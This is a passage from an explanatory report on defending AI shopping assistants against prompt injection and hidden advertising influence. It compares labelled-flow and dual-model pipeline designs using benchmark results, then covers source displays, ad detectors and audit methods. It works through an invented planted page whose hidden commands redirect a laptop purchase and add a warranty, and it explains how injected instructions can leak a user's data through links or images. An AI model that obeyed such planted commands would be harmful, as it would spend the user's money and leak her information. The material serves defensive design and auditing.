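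Under such a policy, a basic agent soon gets stuck, because once it reads a single web page, its whole context and everything it decides afterwards are labeled U. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results under names, as in Willison's design, so that the planning model's context remains T. If the planner needs information from a page, it can open the page and accept the U label, or it can query a quarantined model that is restricted to a limited set of answers. A yes or no carries only one bit, too little to contain a command, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it.

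Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. By the researchers' count, none succeeded against FIDES with checks on. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there were no attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
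| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES therefore restores some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel. In banking and Slack, it still completes only about half as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Some of the loss occurs because the model handles stored names poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

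Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because an unprotected agent is safe only if a person approves everything consequential it does. They measured the share of tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. Using the o3-mini model, the basic agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own improved version, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia knows the policies in advance and can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten jobs, she approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. People who see constant approval requests soon click "OK" without reading, so she is more likely to pay attention to each request if there are fewer of them.

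In a test on imitation Reddit and GitLab sites, planted text diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia blocked every attack and never had to ask for approval. But the tasks were to upvote a post or comment on it, which an agent can do without reading the post, whereas comparing laptops requires reading the untrusted content.

Adaptive attackers do much less damage to this kind of defence, because rewording an attack can't change a label that ordinary software has assigned. The guarantee depends on correct labels and sensible policies, and it assumes that the tools are trustworthy, including their descriptions, which the planning model reads. Many MCP servers come from strangers, and a server's operator could put a sales pitch in a tool's description, which these systems don't check for attacks.

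### One planted page in three pipelines

Suppose the student asks her agent to find the best laptop under $500 and order it. The search returns a magazine's test results, a page from the maker of the Corvell 13, and a planted page about the Larkfield 14. The planted page gives the battery life as 20 hours, when it is actually nine. It also contains two hidden commands, one to leave other laptops out of the comparison and one to add a $99 warranty to any order.

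In a plain pipeline, one model reads everything and has access to the shop. It may resist the commands, especially if its developer has trained it to. If it follows them, the student gets a Larkfield and a warranty she didn't ask for.

A dual-model pipeline would handle the request like this.

1. The privileged model reads only the student's request and plans a search, a comparison and an order for one laptop.
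2. The controller runs the search and stores the three pages as $PAGES.
3. The quarantined model compares the pages and picks a laptop, which the controller stores as $CHOICE.
4. The privileged model orders $CHOICE without knowing what it is.

The plan has no step for buying a warranty, so that command fails. The command to ignore other laptops can still work, because the quarantined model reads it along with the pages about the rivals. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a stricter arrangement for product advice. A separate model reads each review and fills in a few fixed categories, and another step combines the results. For the student, each model would read one page and return a price and a battery life, and ordinary software would compare the numbers. The planted page could then affect only the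 Larkfield's entry, but that entry would still list a battery life of 20 hours, and the Larkfield would probably win.

A labelled-flow pipeline can follow the same steps, but $CHOICE has the label U because it came from web pages. Under a strict policy, the agent can't place the order until the student approves it. Under the looser policies in Costa's experiments, which didn't check the details of an action, the order would go through. A developer might also let the agent act on a choice from a fixed list, since a choice among three laptops carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. That is far too little to carry a command, but it is enough for Larkfield's maker to determine which of the three laptops the student buys.

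| Planted text | Plain pipeline | Dual-model pipeline | Labelled-flow pipeline, strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to add a warranty | May work | Fails | Fails |
| Command to ignore rivals | May work | May work unless separate models read the pages | The same, but the student must approve the order |
| False battery claim | Probably believed | Probably believed | Probably believed, but the student must approve the order |

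### False claims that break no rule

The last row of the table shows the central limit of these designs. They restrict what untrusted text can make a system do, but they don't check whether the text is true. The false battery claim isn't a command, and a quarantined model that reports it faithfully is working as designed. The same applies to an article a brand paid for or a magazine ranking shaped by affiliate commissions.

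If the student had asked only for advice, even the strict policy would have stopped nothing, because FIDES checks labels before tool calls but not before replies. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential. A developer can add a check on replies, but if it blocked everything derived from the web, the assistant couldn't use its search results at all. The researchers also left some successful attacks out of their final count because those attacks changed only the text of a reply, not the agent's actions. This is reasonable in a study of hijacked agents, but a change to the text alone could still persuade the student to buy a particular laptop.

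The models show a similar gap. Chen and colleagues found that planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5 in only 0.2% of AgentDojo's attacks, and against Gemini 3 Pro in 2.3%. In SEP, a test where the model processes a piece of text, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. The models may have followed SEP's planted requests because most of them are harmless, and a request to speak well of a laptop looks harmless too.

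The strictest form of separation, which security engineers call non-interference, requires that changing a protected input has no effect on anything an observer can see. Answer independence is non-interference with the ads as the protected input, and an assistant can achieve it because it doesn't need the ads to answer well. Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too restrictive even for keeping an agent's secrets. For web pages, it would defeat the purpose of searching, since the student wants the magazine's test results to change the answer.

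An assistant can still limit how much any one page affects its answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that no single review should have an undue effect on a recommendation. The assistant could ignore the 20-hour claim unless other sources supported it. This works only if the sources are independent, and the articles praising the Apollo-9 smartwatch were not.

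## Showing readers who supplied each part of an answer

An assistant's software may accurately record which page, shop or advertiser supplied each part of an answer. The record helps the student only if she can see or hear it, and many ways of presenting an answer leave it out.

### Sending a reply in parts

An assistant's server can send the app a reply as one string of text, which the app displays in a single style. Or it can send a list of parts, each with a type, a supplier and content. For the laptop question, the types might be assistant text, quotation, tool data and ad. The app has a fixed design for each type, so it might draw every ad in a bordered box with the advertiser's name at the top. ChatGPT's ad card already reaches the app as separate data.

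The software that fetched the material has to set its type. If the model wrote the whole reply and put tags around the ad, a planted instruction could make it leave the tags out. An advertiser could also put a fake closing tag inside an ad, making the rest look like the assistant's own words. With typed parts, the model writes only the assistant text. To show a price, it writes a reference such as $PRICE1, and the app replaces it with the shop's record, much as the controller does in Willison's dual-model design. The model can choose where the record goes but can't reword it.

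Showing who supplied each part of an answer doesn't stop the model from repeating a supplier's claims as its own. A model that has read "a student favourite" in a shop's data can still write "students love it" in its own part, and the app will display that as the assistant's text. Hiding ads from the model prevents this for ads, but not for web pages and tool results.

### Quoting instead of paraphrasing

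In the earlier forum post example, paraphrasing turned one employee's enthusiasm into a laptop's "reputation for long battery life". A quotation could have kept the exclamation marks and the words "ok yes I work there". Software can also compare a quotation with the stored page and block it if the words don't match. Checking a paraphrase is much harder, because its words are supposed to differ from the source's.

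Readers seem to like excerpts from sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users of AI tools, who tended to prefer excerpts because they were easier to check. One liked being shown "exactly which part was taken from the source". Several had followed an assistant's links to sites that were fake or didn't exist.

The model still chooses what to quote, and it could end the quotation just before the employee's admission. Quotation also puts a seller's exact wording into the answer, which gives shops a reason to write slogans that a model is likely to quote. For a simple fact such as a price, the number and the shop's name are enough.

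### Frames for other people's software

Websites often put ads in frames, which are web pages displayed inside another page. If a frame comes from a different site, the browser prevents its code from reading or changing the page around it. A sandboxed frame has further restrictions, such as a ban on opening new windows. An ad for the Larkfield 14 could display anything in its own rectangle, but it couldn't read the student's conversation or edit the answer above it.

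Assistants now use frames for whole apps. In January, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool return an interactive display, such as a chart or a form. A shop could use it to show the student a table of laptops that she can sort by price. Claude and ChatGPT support the extension. The assistant's app draws the display in a sandboxed frame. The app can inspect the display's template beforehand, log messages from the frame, and require the user's approval before the display calls a tool.

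According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), ChatGPT and Claude both put one frame inside another. The assistant's page already has a content security policy, which controls what the page may load and which scripts it may run, but a shop's display may need different permissions.

Even inside a frame, a shop could imitate the assistant by copying the assistant's typeface and writing "I recommend the Larkfield." The app therefore has to draw the border and the shop's name outside the frame, where the shop can't alter them.

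The frame also has an official channel to the model. According to the launch announcement, an MCP display can send follow-up messages and "quietly update the model's context for later". This is useful if the student selects a laptop in the shop's table and then asks about it. But the shop could also add a note that she prefers Larkfield, and the model might act on it in its next answer. The log would contain evidence of this, but someone would have to check it.

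### Links and images

A link's text doesn't have to match its address, so a link labeled "official driver download" can lead to any site. An app can show the name of the destination site beside the link, but redirects are common in MCP ads, so the named site may just forward the reader to another one.

Links can also leak information. A planted instruction could make the model write a link with the student's name and budget in its address, and if she clicks it, the attacker's server receives both. A remote image is more dangerous, because an app that loads images automatically sends the request without a click. A cautious app loads images only from approved servers and refuses links the model composed. It may still show a malicious link that was already in the search results.

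Showing the site's name doesn't help when the dangerous page is on the assistant's own domain, as the fake ChatGPT outage notice was. A provider could put a permanent banner on such pages, outside the area that users control, with the words "A ChatGPT user made this page". It could also move them to a separate domain, as GitHub does with its users' websites.

### The laptop answer drawn twice

Here is an invented answer with everything blended together.

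> I'd pick the Larkfield 14. It costs $479 and has nine hours of battery life. It keeps up with campus life, it's a student favourite, and its owners love it. The Corvell 13 lasts eleven hours but costs $495.

The next version makes the same recommendation from the same material, but each supplier has its own part.

| Supplier | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Assistant | I'd pick the Larkfield 14 because it's $16 cheaper, unless you need the Corvell 13's longer battery life. |
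| Magazine test (earns commission on links) | "The Larkfield ran for nine hours and the Corvell for eleven." |
| Forum post | "Honestly I LOVE my Larkfield, the battery goes forever!!! (ok yes I work there)" |
| Shop's data | Larkfield 14, $479, "a student favourite". Corvell 13, $495. |
| Ad from Larkfield's maker | "Keeps up with campus life." Opens larkfield.example |

The student can now see that most of the praise for the Larkfield comes from people who want to sell it. In the first version, the only independent evidence was the battery test, and it favoured the Corvell.

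The second version has 74 words, including the suppliers' names, compared with 38 in the first, and takes up five blocks on the screen instead of one short paragraph. It also reads less smoothly, and to compare the laptops in detail the student has to match the magazine's battery figures with the shop's prices. Once the employee's admission is visible, the forum post is hardly worth including, and leaving it out shortens the answer to 58 words. A student in a hurry can stop after the first line.

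### Where the boundaries disappear

Some useful sentences have no single supplier. "The Larkfield is $16 cheaper but runs for two hours less" combines the shop's prices with the magazine's test results, and the model did the subtraction, so the app has to show the sentence as assistant text. The app can list both sources after the sentence, but the reader has to work out which source supplied which fact. Attaching a source to every phrase would be more precise but would make a long answer tiring to read.

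Copying an answer into an email or an essay usually removes the boxes and borders. Typed parts help a little, because a "copy" button can leave out the ad and add the other suppliers' names in plain text. But the student can delete the names, or miss them by selecting the text by hand instead of using the button.

Phones have little room for a sidebar, and people using a touch screen can't hover over a link to preview it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that Google's AI Overviews showed up to three sources beside the summary on a desktop, but might show none on a phone until the user tapped "Show more".

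### Answers read aloud

A voice assistant can't use borders or typefaces to separate the parts of an answer. The listener hears one part after another, often in the same voice, and can't glance back to check who supplied a claim. Spoken at 150 words a minute, the blended laptop answer would take about 15 seconds and the separated one about 30.

Amazon already sells ads in conversations with its Alexa+ assistant. Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025) describes product recommendations that mix organic and sponsored options, at first only on the Echo Show, which has a screen. By June 2026, Amazon also offered Conversational Ads, which can run as audio and put "brand messaging into personalized, natural dialogue", according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Advertisers with existing sponsored campaigns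 take part automatically.

Later that month, Amazon introduced ads that let customers complete a purchase by talking. In Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), someone sees an ad for Papa Johns and starts an order, and Alexa suggests a large pepperoni based on their favourite toppings from past conversations. The customer may take this as a thoughtful reminder from their assistant, although it comes in the middle of an ad. These ads also run on the Echo Show, so a written label is possible, but someone cooking across the kitchen won't read it. Amazon's announcements don't explain how Alexa identifies a spoken ad to the listener.

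American guidance on this is brief. The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013) tells advertisers to consider whether an audio disclosure has "an adequate volume and cadence" and to put any disclosure near the claim it concerns. In a conversation, that would probably mean a notice just before the ad and another when the answer resumes. A second voice or a short tone could also mark where the ad begins and ends.

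There is little evidence on which of these would work. The children's game study described at the FTC's workshop tested speech together with a written label, so it doesn't show how well speech works alone. *Reducing Reactance to Ads by Voice Assistants* (2025) found that letting people customise the ads on a smart speaker can make them less resistant to the ads, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at recognising one.

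### Whether people use source displays

Source displays are already common. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined nine assistants in July 2025 and found that all of them put references within the text. Six also showed references in a sidebar, and five in a list at the bottom. They then asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of the assistants' answers, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5.

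*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of displaying sources in a larger experiment, in which 372 Americans each wrote a short essay on a policy question with an assistant's help. The sources appeared behind a button, on a card that appeared when the writer hovered over a citation, in a list below each reply, or in a sidebar level with the text. The figures are averages per person.

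| Display | Hovers over source cards | Hovers over citations in the text | Times they opened a source | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 5.5 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Pop-up card | 6.2 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List below the reply | 26.0 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 52 |

Visible cards got far more hovers, but some of those may have been accidental, since a mouse crossing the screen is bound to pass over a large sidebar. The number of card hovers also understates how well the pop-up design did, because each hover over a citation brought up a card. People with pop-ups opened the fewest sources, perhaps because the preview was enough for them. A preview is often enough to show who supplied a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

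These people had more reason than most to look at sources, because they had watched a video about the display and had to cite at least four sources. Even so, they saw about 26 citations each and opened a source fewer than five times, whichever display they used.

He and Liu's estimates imply that the sidebar helped only when the assistant supplied many citations. A language model graded the essays for critical thinking, and the sidebar group scored lower than the button group up to about 18 citations and higher beyond that, according to the estimates. A single answer about laptops would have far fewer citations.

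Displaying sources can also persuade people. In an earlier experiment with 394 participants, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) found that the sidebar increased people's agreement with claims about the topic, compared with an assistant that showed no sources. The size of this effect is uncertain because the main estimate is for a conversation with no citations, and the effect seems to shrink as citations are added.

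The evidence on trust is mixed. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) found that the 20 people who used Microsoft's Copilot considered answers with citations more trustworthy but felt no need to check them. In an experiment with 5,151 Americans, Warren and colleagues found only small differences between answers with source icons, confidence ratings or neither. The participants were also poor at spotting errors, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and incorrect ones 3.63. One incorrect answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. But the participants saw only screenshots, so they couldn't open any sources.

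People report checking answers more often than they click on citations. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American users, and about 95% said they sometimes verified what a chatbot told them. This is compatible with the very low click rate that Pew found for AI Overviews, because the most common way of checking in the survey was to look up more information online. Such checks may be less independent than they seem, since Seymour's participants often turned to the same sources that Copilot had used.

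None of these experiments included an ad or measured whether people knew who had supplied a particular sentence, so they can't show how many students would recognise "a student favourite" as the shop's opinion, even in the separated answer.

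## How to test whether an answer has been influenced

A test of influence has to find out what the assistant would have recommended if nobody had paid. Even a good source display can't show this, because it only shows the student which parts of an answer came from a seller. As described earlier, Qiu and Mei define influence by comparing the probability of recommending product *x* with and without an intervention such as a payment, while the user's preferences *u* and the situation *c* stay the same.

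To measure that difference, someone has to switch the payment on or off, because observation alone can mislead. For example, Larkfield's maker might advertise most heavily after releasing a good laptop. The assistant would then recommend the Larkfield more often while the ads ran, even if the ads had no effect on the assistant.

### Four kinds of influence

Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four tiers, according to what the payment changes. The laptop examples here are invented.

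| What the payment changes | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Product mentions | "Try the Larkfield 14" | Search the text for the name |
| Framing | The answer treats low weight, the Larkfield's strong point, as what matters most | Compare many answers with ones written without the payment |
| The user's behaviour | An agent searches only a shop that pays for referrals | Trace the purchase back to the choice of shop |
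| The user's preferences | After months of such answers, the student cares mostly about weight | Follow users over time |

Software can easily find a product's name, though the name alone doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. Framing is harder to detect because there may be no name to find. Qiu and Mei describe it with a sum over the possible frames, written here as *f*:

$$P(x \mid u, c) = \sum_f P(f \mid u, c)\; P(x \mid f, u, c)$$

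Suppose the assistant recommends the Larkfield in 50% of answers that focus on weight and 10% of answers that focus on battery life. If a quarter of its answers focus on weight and the rest on battery life, the overall rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 20%. If a payment raises the share that focus on weight to 37.5%, the overall rate becomes 25%. Every one of those answers could have appeared without the payment, so nobody can detect the influence by reading a single answer.

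A payment can redirect what a user does even when the answer itself is accurate and balanced. "Check reviews before buying" could be ordinary good advice or a way to send people to a review site that pays. An investigator has to work out whether the user would have gone there anyway. When an agent does the shopping, the user may never learn that other shops were available, and the shops the agent didn't search have no chance of a sale.

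Preferences change gradually over many conversations, so there is no single answer to examine. The student may think her new interest in light laptops was her own idea, and her friends or other ads may have contributed to it. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence that deployed assistants shape commercial preferences, though they cite experiments in which conversations with models changed people's political opinions.

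The order of difficulty isn't strict. A branded object in a generated picture can be harder to find than slanted text, for example.

### Looking for ads in the text

In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues tried to detect blended ads automatically. They collected 11,303 answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat and had GPT-4 insert ads into 6,401 of them. They trained small language models to judge whether one sentence would have followed another in an answer without ads. Qiu and Mei describe both the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the recall (the share of ads found) as high.

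An advertiser can try to avoid such a detector by changing the style of the ads. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors against this tactic in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*. They trained the detectors on a larger collection of answers with inserted ads, then had models write new ads for the same products in four styles. The ads were either overt or covert, and appealed to either emotion or reason. For the covert ads, they told the model to hide that it was promoting something.

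The table compares five of the detectors on ads like those in their training data and on covert, rational ads written by newer models. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar ads found | Covert ads found | F1, familiar | F1, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, token by token | 99.8% | 98.9% | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| BERT, token by token | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.985 | 0.944 |
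| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 80.8% | 0.971 | 0.876 |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 59.2% | 0.958 | 0.741 |
| Random forest, words only | 91.4% | 43.0% | 0.898 | 0.554 |

The detectors that classified each token did best, perhaps because they could use the whole answer as context. The random forest, which uses only the words in a sentence, is light enough to run on a phone but missed more than half of the covert ads. Overt emotional ads were easy to find, and most of the language-model detectors caught more of them than of the ads they were trained on.

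ModernBERT's results are impressive, but 31% of the test answers contained ads. Its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the answers without ads. At that rate, if only one answer in 1,000 contained a blended ad, about two thirds of its alarms would be false. It was worse at marking exactly which words belonged to the ad, with an F1 score of 0.798 on familiar ads and 0.691 on the covert ones, so an ad blocker that relied on it would sometimes remove too much or too little.

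All these ads were added to finished answers. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method that fits the sponsored product into the answer's structure. When a user asks about herbal supplements for bloating, the model includes the sponsored supplement in its list of recommendations, while an older method adds a promotional sentence after the advice. A detector has much less to recognise in a plain list entry.

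These detectors recognise advertising language, not payment. An assistant that paraphrases an enthusiastic forum post may sound like an ad even though nobody paid, and a paid mention may sound neutral. A detector could help an auditor choose which answers to investigate, but it can't establish what caused them.

### Audits of live systems

Emma Lurie and three colleagues ran an early audit of ads in ChatGPT, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026). They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial makeups. They used 335 prompts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) puts the number of conversations at 127,801, about 35 for each ad.

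Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so an extra $10,000 lowered them by about 18%. Lurie and colleagues couldn't explain the pattern, and it doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people. They found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

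The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI says they are, but that doesn't show whether they influenced the answers. In one example from the audit, someone asked how to build muscle, ChatGPT's answer discussed protein, and the ad below it was for HelloFresh's high-protein meals. The ad system probably matched the ad to the conversation, but an answer slanted towards the advertiser's product could look the same from outside.

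*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) compares the ads with the answers more directly. Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking such ads. The company's researchers sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts on 23 July and got 12,974 ads, all below the answers. The answer named the advertiser in 4.44% of these cases and cited the advertiser's website in 3.63%.

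Even if the ads had caused every one of those mentions, they would have raised the rate at which answers named the advertiser by only 4.44 points on average. The true effect is probably smaller, since an answer about hotels might name Booking.com without an ad. But the effect could still be large for a few advertisers, and the figure doesn't measure changes in framing or the omission of rivals.

In Google's AI Mode, the answer cited the advertiser's website in 11.53% of cases. This doesn't show that Google favours its advertisers, because the ads come from search campaigns, and companies that run large ones may also have pages that rank well in ordinary search. About one in seven of ChatGPT's ads was no closer to the question than a randomly chosen ad, which would also reduce how often its answers cite the advertiser. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of Microsoft's Copilot.

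### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that payments from Larkfield's maker have raised its recommendation rate from 20% to 25%. She plans to ask the student's question in many new chats, half with the payments in effect and half without. The number of answers she needs in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

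where *p*₁ is 0.20 and *p*₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the payments have no effect, there is a 5% chance that the test will wrongly report one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 answers in each group.

Detecting a rise from 20% to 35% would take about 135 answers per group, while detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take about 25,600. The smaller rise could still matter commercially. If people ask an assistant a million laptop questions a week, one percentage point is 10,000 extra recommendations.

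The auditor may need more answers for several reasons.

- Software has to decide which laptop each answer recommends. If it gets one answer in ten wrong at random, the rates of 20% and 25% will look like 26% and 30%, and she needs almost 2,000 answers per group. Maier and colleagues found that errors in this step could change a measured rate by tens of points, so she should also read a sample herself.
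- Answers from the same account may resemble each other. With ten answers from each account and a correlation of 0.1 between them, she needs about 2,100 per group.
- If she tests 100 brands at the 5% level, about five will appear to benefit by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number to about 2,600 for each brand.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that the answers weren't influenced. If both groups of 1,100 answers recommend the Larkfield 20% of the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference is still about 3.3 points in either direction. To reduce it to one point, the auditor would need about 12,300 answers per group.

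### The missing comparison group

Outsiders can collect thousands of answers, but they usually can't get answers from the same assistant without the advertising to compare them with. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their flight experiments by writing the system prompts and choosing the sponsors themselves. Their results show how a model responds to such instructions, but not whether a company gives them to its own assistant.

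If ChatGPT gives different recommendations on its plans with ads than on the more expensive plans that OpenAI keeps ad-free (Plus, Pro and its business plans), ads may not be the cause. The ad-free plans can also come with different models or higher limits, which could change the recommendations.

According to Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*, users of free ChatGPT accounts can turn ads off, but Go subscribers can't. An auditor could open many free accounts, turn off ads in a random half, and compare the answers to test whether having ads in an account changes them. However, if OpenAI had trained its model to favour advertisers, or if its search system ranked their pages higher for everyone, both halves would get the same slanted answers, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that there was no influence.

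Because ads reached different countries at different times, testers can also compare countries with and without them. After the first American tests, OpenAI (2026) chose Canada, Australia and New Zealand for its next pilots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Larkfield's recommendation rate rose from 20% to 26% in a country where ads had just started, and from 20% to 24% in a similar country without them. The estimated effect of ads would be 2 percentage points, assuming both rates would have changed equally without ads. Ads now run in 89 countries, which leaves fewer for comparison.

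An auditor could also buy ads for a little-known brand in randomly chosen weeks and check whether ChatGPT recommended it more often in those weeks. This would be a real experiment because she would control the payment. SE Ranking has already bought ChatGPT ads to see how much traffic they brought, which suggests that the method is practical. It might still miss favours that a platform does only for its biggest customers, or effects that take months to appear.

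### What different investigators can establish

Qiu and Mei point out that outside auditors usually can't see the scores that determine which pages a model reads. An auditor with internal access can see them, and the provider can also run experiments on its own users.

| Investigator | Can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Where ads appear, who gets them, and how often answers name the advertiser | Usually can't tell what caused a recommendation |
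| Auditor with internal access | Whether advertisers' material reaches the answering model, and whether answers change when the ads do | Sees only what the provider makes available, and the system may change afterwards |
| Provider | All of this, plus the effects of removing ads for many users over months | Has a financial interest in the result |

The most convincing evidence would probably come from tests that an independent auditor designs and the provider runs. The auditor should choose the questions and draw the sample of logs, because the provider could otherwise pick the cases that made it look best. To protect users' privacy, the auditor could work inside the provider's systems and take away only counts.

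### Evidence a provider could supply

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased" with ads running. The provider could test the first of these claims in four ways.

**Input logs.** If the company kept a complete record of what the answering model received, an auditor could search it for the advertiser material that OpenAI lists as inputs to its ad system, such as landing pages and context hints. The log would have to show how each item got there, because the model may find an advertiser's landing page through an ordinary web search. In Deda's data, 12 answers cited the exact page linked in the ad below them. Comparing a page's search scores with and without data from the ad system would show whether that data had raised its score. The log should also list the advertisers that lost the auction, since they too might have influenced the answer.

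The provider could replay an answer by generating it again with the same model, question, context, retrieved pages and random draws, but different ads. If the ads have no influence, the two answers should match word for word. With chance removed, a few hundred replays could reveal effects too small to detect in thousands of live answers. Identical inputs don't always produce identical text on large computer systems, so the auditor should first replay some answers with nothing changed. The provider should also repeat the search in some replays, because reusing the same pages would hide any effect of ads on retrieval.

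Zhang and colleagues used a similar paired design to test how context hints affect ad ranking. They built simple ranking systems and ranked the same ads for the same question with and without one advertiser's hints. Across more than 1.19 million comparisons, the hints moved that advertiser's ad up by an average of 0.56 to 1.16 places, depending on the data and the type of hint. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's ranking system, so the effect there may be a different size, but OpenAI could run paired tests on that system.

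**Switch-off tests.** The provider could turn off the whole ad system, including any data it shares with search, for a random group of users and compare their answers with those given to other users. With 100,000 laptop answers in each group and a recommendation rate near 20%, the margin of error would be about 0.35 points. The provider should compare how the answers describe rival laptops as well as how often they recommend the Larkfield, or it will miss changes in framing. To detect effects on behaviour and preferences, it would need to keep the same users in each group for months and compare what they later ask for and buy. It would lose the ad revenue from the group without ads.

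**Training records.** A switch-off test can't detect a preference that the model has already learned, because both groups use the same model. The provider would need to show what training data and rewards it used, and that neither included ad clicks or revenue. If either did, the provider could train two copies of the model, one with that information and one without, and compare their recommendations. This would be very expensive for a leading model, and results from a smaller one might not carry over. A cheaper but weaker test is to check whether, from one version of the model to the next, brands that started advertising gained more recommendations than similar brands that didn't.
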